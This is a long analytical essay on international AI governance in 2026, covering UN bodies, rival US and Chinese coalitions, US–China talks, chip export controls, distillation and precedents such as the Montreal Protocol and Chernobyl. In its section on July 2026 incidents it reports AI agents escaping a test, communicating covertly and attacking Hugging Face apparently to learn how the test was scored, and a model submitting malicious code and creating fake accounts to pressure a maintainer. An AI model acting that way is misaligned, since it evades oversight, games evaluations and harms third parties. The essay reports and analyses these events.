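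China has also promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars over five years, according to Qi and Yin (2026), in *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble*, an article in the state-run Global Times. That is 1,000 places a year, or about seven for each of the 134 countries in the Group of 77 if China divided them equally. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are probably worth more to these countries than the training.

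China supports the UN on the condition that national sovereignty is respected, as called for in the Global AI Governance Initiative it published in October 2023. The initiative also opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs and forming exclusive groups that keep countries from developing the technology. Many governments welcome this principle of non-interference because, under it, cooperation on AI would not come with demands about their politics. The principle also protects China's own controls on the content its AI systems may produce.

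Non-interference is compatible with shared standards and a scientific panel, but hard to reconcile with inspectors who can examine a company's models and report a violation. Wilkinson and colleagues judged that Beijing cannot accept such access. China therefore gains goodwill by supporting UN bodies that have no power over it. The best evidence of a stronger commitment would be a Chinese proposal to let outsiders inspect Chinese developers.

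### The choose-sides letter

The United States has its own coalition, Pax Silica, which it launched in 2025 to secure supplies of AI models, chips and critical minerals. About two dozen countries have joined, including Japan, South Korea and Australia. Members can share investment opportunities in AI projects, and Washington wants them to cooperate on export controls and rely less on US adversaries. In June 2026, 35 countries, including the Pax Silica members, signed a looser "AI Opportunity Statement" declaring a shared vision with the United States, but neither arrangement is binding.

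In August 2026 Reuters saw an undated State Department draft of a letter to those 35 signatories. The draft said that a country could not combine its commitment to Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", and added, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." It did not name China, but a US official confirmed that it was meant to tell countries they could not have it both ways, according to AsiaOne's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), which carried the Reuters report. Reuters could not establish when the department meant to send the letter or whether officials would change it first.

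Kazakhstan had prompted the concern in Washington by becoming the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. The threat to exclude it may not be very credible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Pax Silica is worth 5 to Kazakhstan and WAICO is worth 3. Kazakhstan would rather belong to both, but would choose Pax Silica if it had to pick one. If the United States values Kazakhstan's minerals at 4 and keeping it out of WAICO at only 2, however, Washington would lose more by expelling it than by tolerating its double membership. Kazakhstan could then ignore the letter. A country with fewer minerals and a greater need for American chips would have to take it more seriously.

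Chinese commentators described the draft as coercion. Li Yong, of the China Society for WTO Studies, told the Global Times that Washington wanted to split the world market with a "digital curtain". The criticism serves China's interests, but a split is a real risk. Two blocs with separate standards would find it harder to agree on tests for dangerous models, and each would be more likely to see the other's safety proposals as attempts to gain an advantage. But Reuters reported in AsiaOne that Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models, so China may be less open than it claims.

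Most countries had not joined either coalition. The signatories of the American statement and the members of WAICO would total only 64 countries, about a third of the UN's members, even if no country belonged to both groups.

### Chips, models and a vote

Countries outside the two camps do not all want the same things, but many worry about access to advanced chips. In January 2025 Joe Biden's administration published a rule that limited how many AI chips most countries could buy, including friendly ones such as India, Poland and Switzerland. Trump's administration dropped the rule in May 2025, and in September 2026 it was still debating a replacement, according to Curi. A government planning to build a data centre over several years cannot be sure Washington will let it buy the chips.

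Access to models is equally uncertain. A foreign company can raise its prices or withdraw a service, either by choice or because its government orders it to. Open-weight models reduce this risk because a country can keep using a copy it has downloaded, but the country still needs chips to run it and will eventually want a newer model.

Developing countries also want to help make the rules. When the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel, Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77, asked for frameworks that guarantee the "fair inclusion of developing countries", according to the United Nations. Each country has one vote in the General Assembly, which gives poor states far more influence there than in the G7 or at invitation-only summits. These votes help them decide what the UN discusses, but cannot make an American company share a model.

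Richer middle powers often want more done on safety. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants "a single set of global principles and standards" and plans to make AI the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, told the General Assembly that countries could compete, cooperate or slow down, and that he preferred to cooperate. These governments could write common standards without the United States and China, but most frontier developers would be outside their jurisdiction unless the governments made compliance a condition of selling AI in their markets, as the EU has done.

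Many governments say they want "AI sovereignty". The phrase has no agreed definition, but it usually means being able to use and control important AI systems without needing another country's permission. This differs from legal sovereignty, because a state can have full authority over its territory and still be unable to run its hospitals' software if a foreign supplier withdraws.

Complete independence in AI would require chip factories, electricity, data centres, models and skilled engineers, which hardly any country can provide alone. Most governments therefore try to control only some of these. India subsidises computing power for its researchers and start-ups. Swiss public universities released an open model called Apertus in 2025, and France supports Mistral. A country may also accept American chips if the data centre is on its own soil and under its own law.

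The pursuit of AI sovereignty could make binding rules harder to agree on. A treaty restricting the release of open weights might reduce the danger from models that can't be recalled once released, but it would also take away poorer countries' best protection against being cut off from AI. They might accept such a treaty if it guaranteed them access to safe models and computing power. Countries made a similar trade under the NPT, giving up the bomb for a promise of help with civil nuclear energy. The nuclear powers kept that promise only in part, so AI negotiators would probably have to offer something more definite.

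### The case against a global regime

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration objects that international bodies promote "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that the Chinese Communist Party increasingly influences them. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that the administration would rather set standards in practice by persuading other countries to use American technology. If foreign hospitals and banks run on American systems, they will tend to follow American rules without any treaty.

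The most serious objection is that the United States could lose its advantage. American companies lead in frontier AI, so a limit on development would set the United States back more than countries that have no frontier development to slow. If China cheated, the United States might lose its lead without becoming any safer. As with the companies' argument about China, the best reply is that the objection has little force against a duty to report incidents, or against limits that also bind China and that each side can check. It is therefore a good reason to insist on verification, but not to vote against a panel of scientists.

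Another worry is censorship. Reuters' *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023) reports that the United States warned against using AI to censor or repress people at the Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023. China requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and a global body with a mandate to prevent "harmful" content might give such rules international approval. The disagreement over human rights in Geneva makes this concern realistic. Negotiators could avoid much of the problem by limiting a treaty to dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control, and excluding political speech. Kratsios could answer that mandates tend to expand. A treaty could guard against that by requiring each party's consent to any extension, as the Council of Europe convention does for amendments, but this would make the treaty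 slow to adapt.

Rivals have sometimes tried to use UN bodies for their own ends. A Chinese official led the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, from 2015 to 2022, while Chinese companies proposed facial recognition standards there. Developing countries often adopt ITU standards, so this could help Chinese suppliers. But in 2022 an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, beat a Russian candidate for the agency's leadership by 139 votes to 25. The United States can win these contests when it takes part. If it leaves, China can more easily gain control of UN bodies, since Chinese experts and diplomats will still attend. As a safeguard, no more than two of the scientific panel's 40 members may share a nationality.

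Enforcement would be weak, as critics say, because the UN has no police and the Security Council's permanent members could veto action against themselves. A regime might restrain law-abiding countries while others ignored it. But it can be useful without punishing anyone, for example by giving governments a common account of an incident or an early warning about a dangerous model. In the worked game, even fairly unreliable monitoring could deter cheating if a rival could respond in time. States could also withhold advanced chips from violators, since only a few companies make the chips and the machines that produce them.

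The United States and its allies control much of that supply, so a regime they opposed would lose its most useful means of enforcement. American refusal therefore makes the objection about weak enforcement partly self-fulfilling. But the United States does not refuse every agreement. The NYU Center on International Cooperation notes that, alongside the UN meetings, Washington was pursuing a narrow deal with China on AI incidents, even though it cites Chinese influence as a reason to avoid the UN.

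## The US–China talks on AI in 2026

The United States and China build most of the world's frontier AI, so an agreement between them could cover companies that no UN body can reach. PBS News wrote in *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) that each government regarded the other as the problem. Even so, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and reached a few limited understandings on AI, none legally binding. The two countries had one earlier result to build on, a November 2024 affirmation by Xi and Joe Biden that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

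Some of the 2026 understandings appear in official texts, while others are known only from what one American told the press.

| Understanding | Official texts | Remarks by one official |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI, September | Each government announced it in its own text | The US treasury secretary expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models |
| Channel for AI incidents, September | Each government announced it in its own text | He said it was for "serious" incidents |
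| "Minimum guardrails", November | Absent from China's official account | Trump described it to NBC |
| Humans in major military action, November | Absent from China's official account | The treasury secretary described it to CNBC |

### From Beijing to Washington

Shortly before Trump visited Beijing in May, Kratsios alleged that Chinese organisations were trying to steal American companies' frontier AI on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The visit led to a joint Board of Trade, which negotiates tariff cuts.

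American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and discussed it again in New York in September 2026, a few days before Trump received Xi in Washington. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry said the talks were part of existing trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and He already knew each other from those consultations and had the authority to make deals. But the arrangement ties AI to tariffs, so the AI talks could also end if the trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027, collapses.

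Trump seemed to want little from the summit. On the morning of 24 September he posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later Xi stood beside him and said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

The two governments published separate texts instead of signing a joint one. Both announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the two sides also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text, printed next to the American one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it AI throughout. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and China "in November 2026". *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, also gives November.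 These differences are trivial, but without a common text neither government can hold the other to its wording.

The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Three days after the visit ended, China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

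Kratsios also warned on X that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Two-way talks suit that position because they create no institution and involve no votes, and either side can end them at will. Read strictly, the warning would also rule out steps that could make the talks more useful, such as a permanent joint staff to study incidents or check whether each side keeps its promises.

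### What counts as an incident?

Neither government has defined an AI incident. It was also unclear what each would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Commentators compared the channel to the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, but those governments did not need to define a missile launch. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the attack began inside a private company's test. To warn Beijing of a similar attack, American officials would first have to learn of it from the company, then decide whether an attack on a commercial website threatens national security.

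Governments will also have reasons to keep quiet about incidents, especially when the other side is unlikely to find out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government loses 2 points through embarrassment and exposed secrets if it reports an incident, and 10 if it is caught hiding one. If an American AI agent gets into a Chinese bank and Beijing has a 50 percent chance of tracing it, the United States loses 5 points on average by staying silent, so it should report the incident. If a model evades its controls inside a Chinese data centre and Washington has only a 10 percent chance of finding out, China loses 1 point on average by staying silent, so it has no reason to report the incident.

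The channel would therefore work best for incidents that the other country might notice anyway. Those reports could still be valuable, because without them the bank might mistake a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. But developers would learn little about failures that stayed inside a rival's laboratories.

An agreed channel may also go unused in a crisis. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In a speech on 10 November 2026, reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent still described the AI channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

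The day before Trump and Xi met in Washington, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a more ambitious series of steps to the UN Security Council. Governments would first make small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify one another's commitments, and finally create a global alert system. The United States and China started with a two-country version of the alert system, which requires neither side to give anything up.

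### "Minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Bessent had said that the meeting would advance the new dialogue and that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

Afterwards Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Minimum guardrails could mean anything from compulsory safety tests to a promise not to help terrorists make weapons. The same day, Trump said he would not allow strong regulation meant to suppress AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) emphasised that contrast.

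China's account of the meeting, the Xinhua report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), does not mention guardrails. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the security risks of AI and always keep it under human control. Trump proposed more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". Trump's description of the guardrails may be accurate, since official accounts often leave things out. But China could deny having agreed to any without contradicting what it published.

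The military understanding has the same weakness. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the agreement broadly as requiring human involvement in any military decision that AI makes, and more narrowly as meaning that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Nobody has said what makes an operation major. If an officer ordered a swarm of drones to attack an island and the drones chose their own targets for the next six hours, the narrower version would permit it because a human launched the operation, but the broader one probably would not.

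The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was much narrower, but both governments included it in their accounts of the meeting. On the day Bessent spoke, American diplomats in Geneva helped block negotiations on a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. The administration evidently found an unwritten understanding with China easier to accept than talks that might lead to a treaty.

It is unclear whether the dialogue held its promised November exchange. The leaders discussed AI that month, which might count, but neither Xinhua's account nor the Reuters report describes a separate session between officials. Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, where Reuters expects them to settle tariff cuts and the trade truce. Even a short written definition of an incident would go further than anything they announced in Shenzhen.

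### Renting American chips from abroad

Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of these chips to China. The restrictions mainly governed where chips went, so Chinese companies could still rent chips in foreign data centres and use them over the internet.

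On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department announced a rule to close this gap. The rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). It took effect on the day the two leaders met.

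According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects that losing this access entirely would double the time between its major releases, from about six months to a year or more.

For Washington, chip controls have an advantage over a treaty because they slow Chinese developers without requiring trust or American restraint. Bessent argued in his CNBC interview that American laboratories need to stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. From Beijing's perspective, the United States is asking for cooperation against a shared danger while holding back only China.

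Roytburg reported that Xi made looser chip controls one of his main requests in September. Xi also criticised protectionism in Shenzhen the day before he met Trump. China has responded with its own controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and the leaders did not settle that dispute either. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) list the new chip curbs among the threats to better relations.

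The controls may weaken the American position over time. The most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy with a licence is the H200, a second-tier model. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips. He thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind. If they catch up, the United States will no longer be able to threaten China with a shortage, and Chinese computing power will be harder to estimate.

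Domestic politics also limits what Trump can offer. Bessent had said that his department and the Commerce Department differed over chips, though he played this down after Shenzhen. As of 3 December, Congress was considering stricter export controls on AI chips in its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (December 2026). If Congress passed them, Trump might be unable to keep a promise to Xi of looser controls, which would be what Putnam called involuntary defection.

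### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Without seeing the stronger model's weights, the developer can reproduce some of its abilities for far less money than it would take to develop them independently. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones.

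On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms prohibit customers from using it to build competing models. Both companies also refuse to serve customers in China, so Chinese developers who want answers from these models have to use intermediaries or disguised accounts, which looks like theft to American officials.

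In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly responded by defending distillation as a standard technique. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) also cites an unnamed US official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, because a company that copies a model and one that runs a busy app on it may both send it millions of questions.

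The accusation makes cooperation on safety harder. The dialogue is supposed to let the two countries compare testing methods. If American officials believe that Chinese companies will copy whatever they can reach, they will hesitate to share tests that reveal what a model can do. Chinese officials may see the accusation as an excuse to cut their companies off from American models after cutting them off from American chips.

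The emphasis on distillation also fits awkwardly with the American argument that China would race ahead during a pause. Copying can bring a developer close to the leader, but it is much less useful for moving ahead. If distillation is the main reason Chinese companies keep up, an American slowdown would slow them too once they had caught up with the existing models. American officials can reply that losing most of the lead would be bad enough, but the more weight they give to distillation, the weaker their case that China would pull ahead.

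### Are they racing for the same thing?

The US and China are in a race only if they are pursuing the same goal. Berkowitz notes that Trump has said the main thing that matters in AI is beating China, and the administration's July 2025 plan is titled *Winning the Race*. Many people in the American industry think the race will end with AI that surpasses humans and then improves itself, which would give its owner a lasting advantage over everyone else.

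Some scholars doubt that China's government is trying to reach superintelligence first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of such an effort. In 2018 he and Stephen Cave had warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talk of a race could do harm even if there wasn't one, because it makes careful development look like weakness and could start a real race.

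China's own plans give this view some support. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims to spread AI through industry, science and public services, with targets of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries have gained most from major technologies by spreading them through the whole economy, even when rivals led in inventing them. If he is right, China could gain a great deal from AI even if its best models remained some months behind.

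Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as his goal, and said in 2024 that his company was short of advanced chips rather than money. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence. China's emphasis on adoption may therefore partly reflect a lack of chips. The export controls prevent anyone from testing this by seeing what the companies would do with more chips. If they used them mostly for larger training runs, the two countries would be in much the same race, but if they used them mostly to serve customers, the sceptics would be right.

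*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026).

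The essay does not set policy, but the Party's editors probably would not have printed it unless the leadership took the subject seriously. It also marks a change of tone from September, when Chinese state media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering designed to help the United States and Trump called similar fears a "sick conspiracy" designed to help China. Chinese regulators appear to be moving in the same direction as Qiushi. On 3 November China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering a system's whole life, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026).

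A government that believes in an intelligence explosion has reason to want limits, but also to fear that a rival will reach one first. The essay is therefore evidence that Beijing understands the danger, but not that it will hold back. China's intentions still matter. In the worked game, if China expected to gain only 7 from racing alone, instead of 10, it would hold back at any danger above 2.5 percent, provided that the United States did too. But if the United States raced because it assumed that China was racing, China would have good reason to race too, which would make the assumption true.

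### Why China resists outside access

Beijing objects to letting outsiders examine its companies' models and training partly because it fears espionage. A foreign inspector might copy a model's weights or learn where China keeps its computing power. Copying weights matters less for the many Chinese models that anyone can already download, though their developers usually keep the training data and methods secret.

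American policy probably makes the objection stronger. An inspector who checked the safety of a training run at DeepSeek or Moonshot would see which chips it used and perhaps which data. That could reveal chips brought into China in violation of export controls, or answers copied from an American model. Cooperating with a safety inspection could therefore lead to sanctions against the company. An agreement could forbid inspectors to pass on such evidence, but Beijing would have to trust Washington to ignore what it learned.

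Sovereignty is a separate obstacle to inspection. Outsiders who examined a Chinese model could document how its political censorship works. At the Copenhagen climate talks, China also refused outside checks on its emissions, even though those figures contained few military secrets. This suggests that a promise to keep findings secret would not fully overcome its resistance to AI inspections. China might accept limits that it policed itself, or checks that did not require foreigners to enter its laboratories.

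### Why the United States resists limits

Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Equal limits on both countries would in principle preserve that lead, so this concern should leave room for a deal. But the administration doubts that China would keep its word, and accusations of theft and smuggling make that doubt easier to defend. Trump's promise in November to block strong regulation went further. It did not depend on what China did, so it sounded more like an objection to regulating the industry at all.

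The administration's description of the threat is also too simple, because American companies benefit from some of the technology their government wants to outpace. Bessent spoke of Chinese models mainly as weapons, but Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the Security Council that the company used the Chinese model because the safeguards on closed American models had blocked its defenders from using them.

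The two refusals leave little to agree on. The United States has no reason to accept burdensome limits that it cannot check, and China will not accept the inspectors who could check them. The two countries can still make promises that require almost no sacrifice, such as leaving humans in charge of nuclear weapons, and arrange exchanges that help each country even if the other is not fully honest, such as a warning that an AI agent has escaped across the border. The understandings of 2026 are all of these two kinds. To agree on limits that would slow either country down, negotiators would need a way to check compliance without exposing China's laboratories.

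## What has overcome refusal in other fields

Governments and companies in other fields have accepted burdensome limits they had earlier refused. In the 1980s the largest maker of ozone-destroying chemicals began to support a ban when it looked profitable. A nuclear accident and a banking collapse pushed governments into agreements they had avoided. Naval powers stopped building battleships when they no longer wanted to pay for them. Nuclear inspectors won access to sensitive plants partly by agreeing to learn as little as possible there. Something similar to each could happen with AI.

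### Why DuPont changed sides

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and electronics. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California suggested that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. The American company DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity, promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont lobbied against limits in the meantime, warning that CFCs supported more than 200,000 American jobs.

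Many American consumers turned against CFC sprays, and the government then restricted them. This left American producers with too many factories, and for more than a decade they could not raise prices faster than inflation. According to Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, DuPont spent about $70 million on research into substitutes in the late 1970s. The company stopped funding the work in the early 1980s, when new rules seemed unlikely. The substitutes would have cost five to ten times as much as the main CFCs, so customers had no reason to buy them while CFCs were freely available.

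In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which revived the threat of regulation. In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for an international limit on CFC production. It expected customers to abandon CFCs if supply was capped, and its research gave it a good chance of selling them the expensive replacements. A treaty would also bind its European competitors, which had gained market share when the United States restricted aerosols on its own.

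Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol a year later. It froze CFC production and required consumption to fall by half by 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman still saw no scientific need for dramatic cuts. Three weeks later, the company said it would stop making the most damaging CFCs, giving up sales of $600 million a year, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. In 1990, the protocol's parties agreed to end CFC production by 2000.

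DuPont attributed its 1988 decision to new evidence of ozone loss over the northern hemisphere, and an executive told Congress that nobody had discussed money that week. The company had earlier opposed further rules, saying that ozone loss would be gradual enough to allow time for research. Maxwell and Briscoe think the crucial decision came in 1986, when officials already understood the commercial prospects. DuPont's research budget fell when the threat of regulation faded and rose when it returned, which supports their view. But DuPont had known of possible substitutes for years, so the prospect of profit changed its position only once a law seemed likely to create the market.

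### Trade bans and a fund

The Montreal Protocol gave reluctant countries a reason to join. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members and prepare to restrict products containing them. A non-member could avoid the import bans if it reported its data and the parties found that it was obeying the limits. Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* explains that the rules were partly meant to keep producers from moving to countries outside the treaty.

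A ban on buying CFC products from non-members puts more pressure on those countries as membership grows. A country might save $40 million a year by staying out but earn $100 million from exporting refrigerators that contain CFCs. If members buy 20 percent of those exports, the ban costs the country $20 million, so it still gains by staying out. At 60 percent, the ban costs it $60 million, so it does better by joining, which then raises the cost of staying out for others.

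Developing countries objected to the Montreal Protocol because rich countries used more than 80 percent of CFCs and had caused the problem. Developing countries' own use was growing quickly, so the treaty could have failed without them. In 1990 the rich countries agreed to set up a fund to help them switch to other chemicals. The fund had allocated $4.5 billion by June 2026, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. Developing countries also got more time to phase out CFCs. They did not get compulsory licences to make the new chemicals, and this protected the profits of DuPont and its largest competitors.

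### Who would profit from AI limits?

Maxwell and Briscoe recommend looking for companies that would gain from a rule, and forming coalitions of "the green and the greedy". In AI, such companies might include auditors, security firms and developers that already test their models thoroughly. Chip makers could gain most. Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that if governments could check how buyers used exported chips, they might not need to ban sales to whole countries. Nvidia would then have a commercial reason to help develop the checks.

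Frontier developers have much more to lose than DuPont did. CFCs were a small and not very profitable part of DuPont's business, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn nearly all their revenue from AI models. The public could also keep its refrigerators after the ban, because other chemicals did the same job. Frontier AI has no comparable substitute, unless smaller or more specialised models can provide most of its medical and economic benefits. Evidence that they can would make a limit on the largest models much easier to accept.

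Withholding advanced chips could serve as the trade penalty, but current American export controls differ from the Montreal rules because a Chinese developer cannot regain access to the best chips by accepting safety limits. A treaty on the Montreal model would offer chips to every country that complied, so the United States could no longer withhold them to preserve its lead. The equivalent of the fund would be shared computing power and guaranteed access to safe models, which many developing countries already want.

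### Agreements after disasters

The discovery of the ozone hole frightened the public and changed DuPont's prospects. In March 2026, Wilkinson and colleagues argued that rapid progress on binding AI rules may become possible only after a similar shock. In a crisis, leaders have to act quickly, opponents find it harder to block them, and the harm from doing nothing becomes easier to see. The opportunity ends when attention moves elsewhere. Chesterman agrees that major changes to international institutions require a crisis, citing the founding of the UN after the Second World War.

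Wilkinson and colleagues examined three crises in detail:

| Crisis | Damage | International result |
|---|---|---|
| Banking collapse, 2007–08 | More than $2 trillion in lost asset value | A new Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules on bank capital |
| WannaCry cyberattack, 2017 | More than 200,000 computers infected in a day | Clearer norms against attacking hospitals and other vital services |
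| COVID-19 | More than 7 million recorded deaths | A pandemic agreement whose important commitments are missing or non-binding |

The pandemic, the deadliest crisis, thus produced little. The paper explains that in the 2008 financial crisis all the major economies suffered at once, regulators understood how the trouble spread, and central banks and the G20 already existed. WannaCry, which locked victims' files and demanded payment, led Britain to improve its own defences, but no international body had the authority to respond. During the pandemic, governments argued about the virus's origins, blamed one another and competed for vaccines.

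These cases were chosen for their differences, so they suggest which conditions help but don't prove it. Even the best result, Basel III, is a set of standards that countries write into their own laws rather than a treaty.

Chernobyl is a better precedent for binding rules. The Soviet reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and Moscow announced the accident only after Swedish monitors detected radiation two days later. By 26 September, the IAEA's members had adopted two treaties. One requires a state to warn others promptly of an accident whose radiation could cross its borders, and the other organises emergency help. The agency had already published voluntary guidelines on both subjects, which gave negotiators a starting point.

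Governments agreed to these treaties quickly, partly because the treaties demanded little. States may choose, for example, whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. Governments accepted a duty to warn within months of the disaster, but a convention on the safety of civil reactors followed only in 1994. Even then they would not let outsiders enforce safety standards, and the convention relies on governments reviewing one another's reports, with no inspectors or penalties.

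### The incidents of July 2026

AI had a smaller shock in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack, apparently in large part to learn how the test was scored.

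That month, in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026).

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. It alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the newspaper report *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) notes that some lawyers think the AI Act's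 research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission's new enforcement powers do not apply to the stage of development at which these agents caused trouble.

Both responses apply existing law to individual companies. By early December, five months after the incidents, governments had adopted no treaty in response, compared with two in the five months after Chernobyl. The nearest equivalent to the duty to warn is the non-binding US–China channel for AI incidents.

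The result fits the conditions Wilkinson and colleagues set out. The known victims were few, nobody died, and most governments could treat the attacks as a problem for American companies. No AI agency had the IAEA's experience or draft guidelines. But the argument is hard to disprove, because its supporters can always say that a crisis that produced no treaty was too small or that governments had prepared badly. The incidents did have some effect. Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack when he called for slower development, and the UN Security Council discussed loss of control two months later.

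Waiting for a larger shock is dangerous if some AI disasters are irreversible. For example, if each serious incident had a 10 percent chance of being irreversible and governments acted only after three, the chance that at least one of the three was irreversible would be 27 percent.

Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to draft agreements in advance, in separate parts that they can combine to suit the crisis. The ozone negotiators did this with hydrofluorocarbons, CFC substitutes that turned out to warm the climate. The United States had a draft ready years before countries agreed to phase the chemicals down in 2016.

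Anton Leicht makes a similar recommendation in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, an essay on his website. He argues that governments' views of AI change too quickly for a comprehensive treaty to survive years of negotiation, so diplomats should keep short, narrow proposals ready. He also warns that leaders can make terrible decisions in a hurry, as he thinks they did at Versailles in 1919.

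### When a race becomes too expensive

Leicht opens his essay with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Britain, the United States and Japan had kept building battleships after the First World War, and four years of sensible arguments had failed to stop them. In his account, agreement became possible only because Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more naval power.

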